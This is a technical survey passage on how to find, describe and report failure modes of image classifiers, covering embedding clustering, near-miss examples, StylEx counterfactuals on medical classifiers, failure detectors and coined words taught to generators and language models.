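In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model for writing the descriptions. They subtracted each class's average from the CLIP embeddings of its photographs, grouped the photographs by the results, and gave GPT-5 mini a collage of ten images from each cluster. The model returned five words or short phrases for what the images had in common.

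This produced nine clusters from 887 photographs of dogs and left out 53% of the photographs. The researchers checked the leading words for eight of the clusters by hand, and each word fitted 79% to 100% of the images in its cluster. Johnson and colleagues found no significant link between this kind of fit and correctness. The classifier's accuracy was 90% overall and 71% on the weakest cluster, whose description mentioned cluttered backgrounds and blur. That cluster had only 14 photographs, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 88%. The next step would be to collect new blurred photographs of dogs.

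To test the method on failures with known causes, Alblas and colleagues added snow, rain, motion blur or black bars and blocks to the same photographs. These changes cut accuracy to 38%. The method found three clusters that mostly matched the changes, with descriptions such as "vertical occlusion" for the bars. It put snow and rain in one cluster, and one description included "indoor", which was not consistently true.

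The method worked less well on 289 pictures of military vehicles from three videos. Almost all the pictures from one poor-quality video fell into a single cluster, where accuracy was 44%. GPT-5 mini described that cluster as "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting" and did not mention the poor quality. It described a cluster with 100% accuracy as "viewpoint, background, lighting, occlusion, snow". A reader could not tell from these descriptions which cluster had the low accuracy. GPT-5 mini had been prompted to say what the images had in common. Showing it successes alongside failures, as VisDiff can, might have produced a more useful answer.

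A vision-language model can also explain its answer, and a tester can edit the picture to check the explanation. In one example from *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), a model dated a street photograph to the 1950s and gave the cars as its reason. After an edit replaced them with cars from the late 1990s, the model answered "1990s", which supports its explanation.

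Scoring written differences automatically is still difficult. *VDiff-Bench* (2026) criticises scores based on shared words because they are sensitive to paraphrase and don't separate omissions from reversed or unsupported claims. It also points to biases in language models used as judges. *VLM-SubtleBench* (2026) provides human-written differences for 1,200 pairs of images, which developers can use to test models that describe differences before applying them to failures.

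### When the describing model shares the blind spot

Suppose the target model uses CLIP's encoder and recognises 85% of all flies but only 60% of those facing left, which make up a quarter of the total. "A fly facing left" is then a true description of a failure, with an accuracy gap of 25 points. But if CLIP's embeddings barely encode direction, a CLIP search for the phrase will return flies facing both ways, with about a quarter facing left. Accuracy on this sample will be about 85%, so the measured gap will be about zero.

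Clustering by CLIP embeddings would mix the two directions, and CLIP would score the phrase about equally on failures and successes, so VisDiff would probably reject the sentence before it got that far. Every step would depend on the same faulty measurement, so each would seem to confirm that direction doesn't matter.

A person can avoid this circularity by removing the images of right-facing flies from the sample by hand, as Johnson and colleagues did when they checked retrieved images themselves. GPT-4 could name orientation as one of the patterns in the CLIP-blind pairs because people had already described the differences in words. A describing model with a different encoder also helps if it can tell the two directions apart. A tester can check this by giving it two sets of fly images that differ only in direction.

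Alblas and colleagues used the same CLIP model as the military classifier and as the source of the embeddings, so their method could have had this problem. For the poor-quality video, however, the embeddings did separate the failing images, and the information was lost in GPT-5 mini's descriptions of them.

Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that embeddings trained on images and text from the web may reflect social biases, so a search that relies on them may be less likely to find errors that affect underrepresented groups.

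### True, complete and predictive descriptions

A description is true if the model does worse on images that fit it, and complete if it covers the whole group of images the model does badly on. If a model fails on zebras in general, "zebras with people" is true but incomplete. Plumb and colleagues measure completeness as the share of the weak group that an algorithm's slices cover. A description is predictive if it helps a reader tell which new images the model will get wrong.

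These qualities can come apart. Take the 1,000 flies again, and suppose that 200 sit on flowers and the model gets 80 of those wrong. The other 70 errors are spread evenly over the remaining 800 photographs. A reader sees one photograph that the model got right and one that it got wrong, and has to pick the error. If only one photograph fits the sentence, the reader picks that one, and otherwise guesses. The expected score is

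1/2 + (a − b) / 2,

where a is the share of all errors that fit the sentence and b is the share of correct answers that fit. For "on a flower", a is 80/150 and b is 120/850, which gives about 70%.

| Description | Images that fit | Accuracy | Gap in points | Flower images covered | Reader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a flower | 200 | 60% | 25 | 100% | 70% |
| On a yellow flower | 50 | 60% | 25 | 25% | 55% |
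| Outdoors | 600 | 81% | 4 | 100% | 60% |
| Seen from behind | 200 | 85% | 0 | 20% | 50% |

"On a yellow flower" passes the 20-point test and "outdoors" fails it, but "outdoors" is more useful to the reader because it covers far more of the errors. A failure report should therefore give both the gap and the share of all errors that fit the description.

When the test uses human readers, it needs a second group who see the same photographs without the description. People may already guess that a model will fail on blurred or cluttered photographs, so only the difference between the groups shows what the description adds.

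Readers also have to agree on what a description means. Johnson and colleagues told their students to avoid descriptions such as "small tennis rackets", because "small" has no clear cutoff. Even "people feeding a giraffe" needed rules before the researchers could label new photographs consistently. The picture had to include at least one person, and either the person had to be holding food or the giraffe had to have some in its mouth.

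## Reporting a failure when no existing word fits

In the invented example of mottled backgrounds, a model errs on some pictures of lichen, gravel and wool but not on others. "Mottled" fits far too many pictures, so a sentence that used it to describe the failure would fail the accuracy-gap test. An engineer still needs to recognise the failing images, count them in stored photographs and collect more for training. Pictures, a trained detector or a newly coined word can help with these tasks instead.

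### Examples with near misses

A folder of failing images is the simplest report, but it can mislead. If eight of ten failures show lichen, most readers will blame lichen. The report can pair each failing image with a near miss, which is a closely similar image that the model gets right. If both images show lichen, the reader has to look for a finer difference between them.

Contrasts of this kind seem to help in medicine. *MiMICRI*, a paper on explaining classifiers of heart images, notes that contrasting examples helped explain predictions in an earlier system, CheXplain. Participants there also pointed out that the same feature can look different in different patients, so a near miss should come from a similar patient.

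Near misses, which resemble the failing image but which the model gets right, may still have the property they are meant to lack. Suppose 100 photographs resemble a failing one and 40 of them have the mottling that causes trouble. If the model gets half of those 40 wrong and almost none of the other 60, it gets about 80 right, and 20 of those have the mottling. About a quarter of near misses drawn at random would then have it. The tester can reduce that share by keeping only images that the model gets right with high confidence, even after small crops and shifts.

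### Learning a group by sight

People can learn to recognise a group of images that a computer found. Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a network to predict survival from microscope slides of bowel tumours. Standard clinical features, such as the spread of the tumour, explained 18% of the variation in the network's risk scores. The researchers then used another network's embeddings to sort small patches of the slides into 200 clusters. The amount of each cluster in a patient's slides explained 73% to 80% of the variation. In the cluster with the highest risk scores, clumps of tumour cells lay next to fat, so the researchers named it the tumour-adipose feature.

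Five people then judged whether each of 200 patches contained the feature. The two pathologists were right 87.0% and 90.5% of the time, and the three people from outside that specialty scored between 90.0% and 95.5%. The comparison is rough with so few people, but recognising the feature does not seem to require a pathologist's vocabulary.

The category resembles one that pathologists had described independently, a sign called SARIFA in which tumour cells touch fat cells directly. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* reports striking similarities between the two, and a 2026 meta-analysis, *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, also reports substantial overlap. People may find it harder to learn a category far from anything they can already describe.

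Another of the clusters that best explained the network's scores contained out-of-focus patches, which tended to get low risk scores. Blur may lower the predicted risk, but these patches also mostly showed less aggressive tumour, which could also explain the low scores.

Recognising a group is easier than predicting a model's errors. Suppose half of 200 photographs have the mottling, and readers who have studied the examples sort 90% of each half correctly. They will flag 100 photographs, 90 of them mottled. If the model errs on half of the mottled photographs and almost none of the rest, it will be wrong on only about 45 of the 100 they flagged. Wulczyn and colleagues measured only recognition. To test a failure report, researchers should also ask readers to predict the model's errors on new images, and compare their predictions with those of people who have not seen the examples.

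### Pairs that differ in one attribute

A pair of images can show a single change and its effect on the model's answer. StylEx, introduced in *Explaining in Style* (2021), makes such pairs with a GAN that has several thousand adjustable numbers, called style coordinates. Changing one coordinate tends to change one visible feature, such as the size of a cat's pupils. StylEx suits reports on recurring failures because it can apply the same coordinate to every photograph, whereas diffusion-guided edits are worked out separately for each one.

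An ordinary GAN may leave out details that matter to the classifier. StylEx therefore rebuilds each training photograph x as an image x′ and penalises the generator when the classifier's answers C differ:

classifier loss = KL(C(x′), C(x)),

where KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For a classifier of retinal disease, changing up to ten coordinates reversed the answer on every image tested. When the researchers trained the generator without the classifier, the same procedure reversed none, because the classifier labelled all the generated retinas healthy.

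StylEx chooses coordinates by moving each one up and down on many images and keeping the one that raises the desired label's score most on average. It then sets aside the images that this change strongly affected and repeats the search on the rest.

People could recognise these changes without naming them. Participants watched two animations of one change and picked which of two others showed the same change. They were right 92% to 98% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other participants described changes in one to four words. For all but one coordinate, the descriptions all shared a word, such as "glasses". This second test used only faces, cats and dogs because ordinary people know the words for them. The matching test needs no vocabulary, so a tester could use it for the mottling.

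### Eight medical classifiers and a panel

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, used StylEx to find out what medical classifiers rely on. They worked in four stages:

1. Train a classifier and check its performance on images kept out of training.
2. Train the StylEx generator on the same images, guided by that classifier.
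3. Find the style coordinates that most affect the classifier's predictions.
4. Show animated pairs to a panel of experts, who describe each change and suggest why it matters to the classifier.

The table lists the eight prediction tasks. The AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Kind of image | Prediction | AUC |
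|---|---|---|
| Front of the eye | cataract | 87.3% |
| Front of the eye | low haemoglobin | 79.1% |
| Front of the eye | high HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar | 70.2% |
| Retina | male sex | 93.9% |
| Retina | high blood pressure | 77.8% |
| Retina | smoking | 70.8% |
| Chest X-ray | abnormality | 96.9% |
| Chest X-ray | Black race, as reported by the patient | 96.1% |

Lang and colleagues wanted each classifier to have an AUC of roughly 80% or more, to be sure it had learned something worth showing. The classifiers for smoking and blood sugar are well below that threshold.

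Each generator had 5,952 style coordinates. The researchers discarded the first 2,048, which tended to produce coarse and often unrealistic changes. They moved each of the others four standard deviations up and down on 1,000 images and counted how often the predicted probability changed by more than 0.15. They set the cut-off so that about ten coordinates per classifier remained.

The panel consisted of machine-learning engineers, social scientists and a clinician for each kind of image. Some of the changes the method found were signs doctors already use, such as spokes in the lens for cataract and an enlarged heart for an abnormal X-ray.

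Other changes were probably confounders, which accompany a condition in the data without being signs of it. Thicker, denser eyeliner raised the predicted chance of low haemoglobin. Women wear more eye makeup than men and tend to have lower haemoglobin, and the eyeliner also raised the classifier's predicted chance that the patient was female.

Exposure affected whether the classifier rated a chest X-ray abnormal. The panel suspected this was because hospitals use portable machines, which vary more in exposure, at the bedsides of sicker patients. The paper's abstract attributes the effect to underexposure, but its results and the panel's notes describe darker, overexposed images. The 2024 journal version contains the same contradiction. Readers can't tell the direction of the effect from the word "exposure" alone, but a pair of images with the classifier's prediction for each would show it.

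The panel also saw changes that could be discoveries. Paler eyelid margins raised the predicted chance of high blood sugar, possibly because of a gland disease that is more common in people with diabetes. In the retinal photographs, more visible vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina, raised the predicted chance that the patient was male, although earlier research had suggested the opposite.

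### What the panel's names add

An animation can show that a change affects the prediction, and naming the change lets people connect it to what they know from outside the images. Once somebody had written "eyeliner", the panel could consider who wears it, and an engineer could look for photographs with and without it.

Naming an attribute also lets researchers check it against the dataset. Higher collarbones lowered the predicted chance that a patient was Black, and collarbones look higher in the front-to-back X-rays that hospitals take of patients in bed. These made up 75.9% of the images of white patients and 68.9% of those of Black patients, which fits the direction of the effect. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) mention this check in a summary with the same title as the paper. They sort the associations into four categories: known, known but worth further statistical study, novel, and probably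 confounded or biased.

The reported checks compare the panel's ideas with earlier literature and the dataset, but not with the classifier's accuracy on new images. Eyeliner could shift many predictions and still cause few errors. A tester could check this by comparing accuracy on women with and without eyeliner. To learn whether the eyeliner itself causes any difference, the tester could compare accuracy on photographs of the same people before and after they remove it.

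The panel's agreement adds little evidence that a name is right, because the social scientists could read the clinicians' descriptions of each change before forming their own views. Having several experts write descriptions separately would be a better check.

How changes are selected matters most for failures without names. The panel did not have time to discuss every change, so one expert in each field chose which to present, favouring those that were clearly visible and physiologically plausible. Lang and colleagues also found changes that experts could see in the animations but could not clearly describe or explain. A report could include these as unnamed pairs, with their measured effect on the prediction.

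### A detector for the failing group

A detector is a small classifier that estimates whether an image belongs to the failing group. The tester can train it on the embeddings f(x) of failures and near misses, using a score such as

w · f(x) + b,

where training sets the weights w and the offset b. An engineer can use it to search an archive, choose images for retraining or send risky ones to a person. It does not explain the failure.

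A detector can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 photographs have the mottling, and the detector flags 90% of these and 2% of the rest. It flags

900 + 1,980 = 2,880 photographs.

If the model is wrong on 50% of mottled photographs and 0.4% of others, it makes about 896 errors, about 458 of them on flagged photographs. People would catch about half of the errors by checking the flagged photographs, which are fewer than 3% of the total.

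A detector built on CLIP's embeddings would share CLIP's blind spots. The target's own embedding is a better choice, because a classifier that gives two images different answers must give them different embeddings. A detector trained on generated images may learn to recognise the generator's flaws instead of the mottling, so the tester should check it on real photographs.

### The argument for new words

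A detector is hard to use in conversation, where a word would be more convenient. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should coin words for the concepts models use. Their argument rests on five premises:

1. People and models divide the world into different concepts. Researchers have, for example, extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.
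2. Understanding and controlling a model both depend on communicating concepts between people and the model.
3. A familiar word hides differences. If researchers label a neuron "sentiment", they may assume that it matches the human idea.
4. A good word omits enough detail to apply in many situations but keeps enough to be informative.
5. Words combine with the rest of language, so one new word makes many new statements possible.

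Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that larger models will come to share human concepts. They reply that adversarial examples will probably persist, and that models with superhuman skill will have concepts that people lack. A failure report doesn't depend on who is right about future models, because a model that errs on some lichen backgrounds and not others already distinguishes between some pictures that people group together.

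A harder objection to answer is that existing words are enough if the description is long enough. Hewitt and colleagues accept that such a description may be possible for any concept, but argue that it would be too cumbersome, as if people had to define "house" whenever they mentioned one. This makes new words convenient rather than indispensable, which is a weaker claim than the "can't" in their paper's title. Convenience is still a good enough reason to coin a word for an unnameable failure, because such a failure by definition has no short description.

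Other researchers would prefer an exact map of a network's workings to any vocabulary. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that such maps can scale to large models, and point out that mapping every connection in a worm's nervous system did not explain how the worm works. An engineer with a failing product also needs a description short enough to put in a report.

Hewitt and colleagues add that the learner must be able to grasp the concept. The fragile patterns that people cannot see don't meet this condition. A new word also needs to be broadly used, which counts against naming very rare failures. If a fault affects one photograph in 100,000, a file of saved examples is probably enough.

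### Teaching a word to a model

Textual inversion, which Gal and colleagues introduced in 2022, teaches an image generator a new word from three to five pictures. It adds an embedding v for that word, leaves the generator's weights unchanged and adjusts v to

minimise the average of ‖ε − ε̂(z, t, v)‖².

Here ε is noise added to one of the pictures, z is the noisy result at step t, and ε̂ is the generator's estimate of the noise when the prompt contains the new word. Training adjusts v to help the generator restore the pictures. The user can then put the new word in other prompts.

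A tester could teach the generator a new word for the mottling, generate images of flies in front of it, and measure the target model's error rate on them. If all the training pictures showed lichen, the word would probably come to mean lichen, so the pictures should also include mottled gravel and wool. The generator may still fail to reproduce the fine pattern. The tester would also have to confirm the failure on real photographs.

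Most of the evidence here about learned words and their meanings comes from language models. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) added new words to Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, and trained only their embeddings. The training data paired answers that showed a behaviour, such as flattery, with the model's ordinary answers. Near misses could provide the same kind of contrast for a visual failure.

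Nobody trained Gemma to define the new words, but it could often describe them. It explained the word for wrong answers as a lack of complete, coherent or meaningful answers. Because a model can invent a plausible definition, the researchers used a plug-in test, which replaces the learned word in the prompt with the description and measures whether the behaviour returns. The score is

(result − usual behaviour) / (training answers − usual behaviour),

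so 100% means that the model matched the training answers.

| Behaviour | Learned word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

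Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger model than Gemma, wrote the long descriptions from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire about each word. Those answers could display the behaviour as well as describe it, so Gemini may have inferred some meanings from the way Gemma wrote.

Some descriptions work on models but make no sense to people. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for its word for single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median length of Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 37 to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Similarly, a phrase for a visual failure could reliably make a generator draw images the vision model fails on, yet mean nothing to an engineer. Such a phrase therefore needs a plug-in test on the generator and a separate test of whether people can use it to sort photographs.

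An ordinary instruction may work as well as a learned word. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, compared the two on another model, Mistral 7B. Answers averaged 53.0 words with a learned word for short answers and 54.7 with a plain instruction. For answers suited to children, the instruction scored 85.7% on the same scale and the learned word 69.2%. Using both learned words together lowered the score for suiting children to 23.4%, which is evidence against the premise that new words combine easily. By contrast, Hewitt and colleagues found that words trained one at a time worked quite well together, and better still when the training used more varied prompts.

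Both behaviours that Park and colleagues studied already had good names, which favours the plain instruction. When no existing words describe a failure, a coined word has no plain instruction to compete with. But testers should try some ordinary phrases before coining a word, because otherwise they can't be sure that none fits.

### A report template

The table applies these methods to the mottling, with invented results.

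| Part | What to include | Entry for the mottling |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Unedited failures from different scenes | 12 photographs: four each of lichen, gravel and wool |
| Near misses | A similar image for each failure that the model gets right with high confidence | 12 photographs of the same materials |
| Measured rate | Errors on new images with and without the property | 100 errors in 200 with it, 1 in 200 without it |
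| Detector | The file, the embedding it uses, and its hit and false-alarm rates on real photographs | Target's own embedding; flags 90% of mottled photographs and 2% of others |
| Tentative name | A label, and what remains uncertain about it | "Mottling A"; the role of contrast is unknown |

To measure the model's error rate on the group, two people should study the examples and near misses, then separately sort new photographs without seeing the model's answers. If they often disagree, the examples don't yet define a group that people can recognise, and the tester should add more near misses before measuring anything. If they agree but the model's error rate is about the same inside and outside the group, they have probably learned the wrong property.

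A plain label such as "Mottling A" is safer than "lichen error", which would lead engineers to collect pictures of lichen. If later tests show that only high-contrast mottling causes errors, the team can narrow the group, retrain the detector and measure the rate again. The old pictures should stay in the file with their original labels so that anyone who used the earlier name can see what changed.
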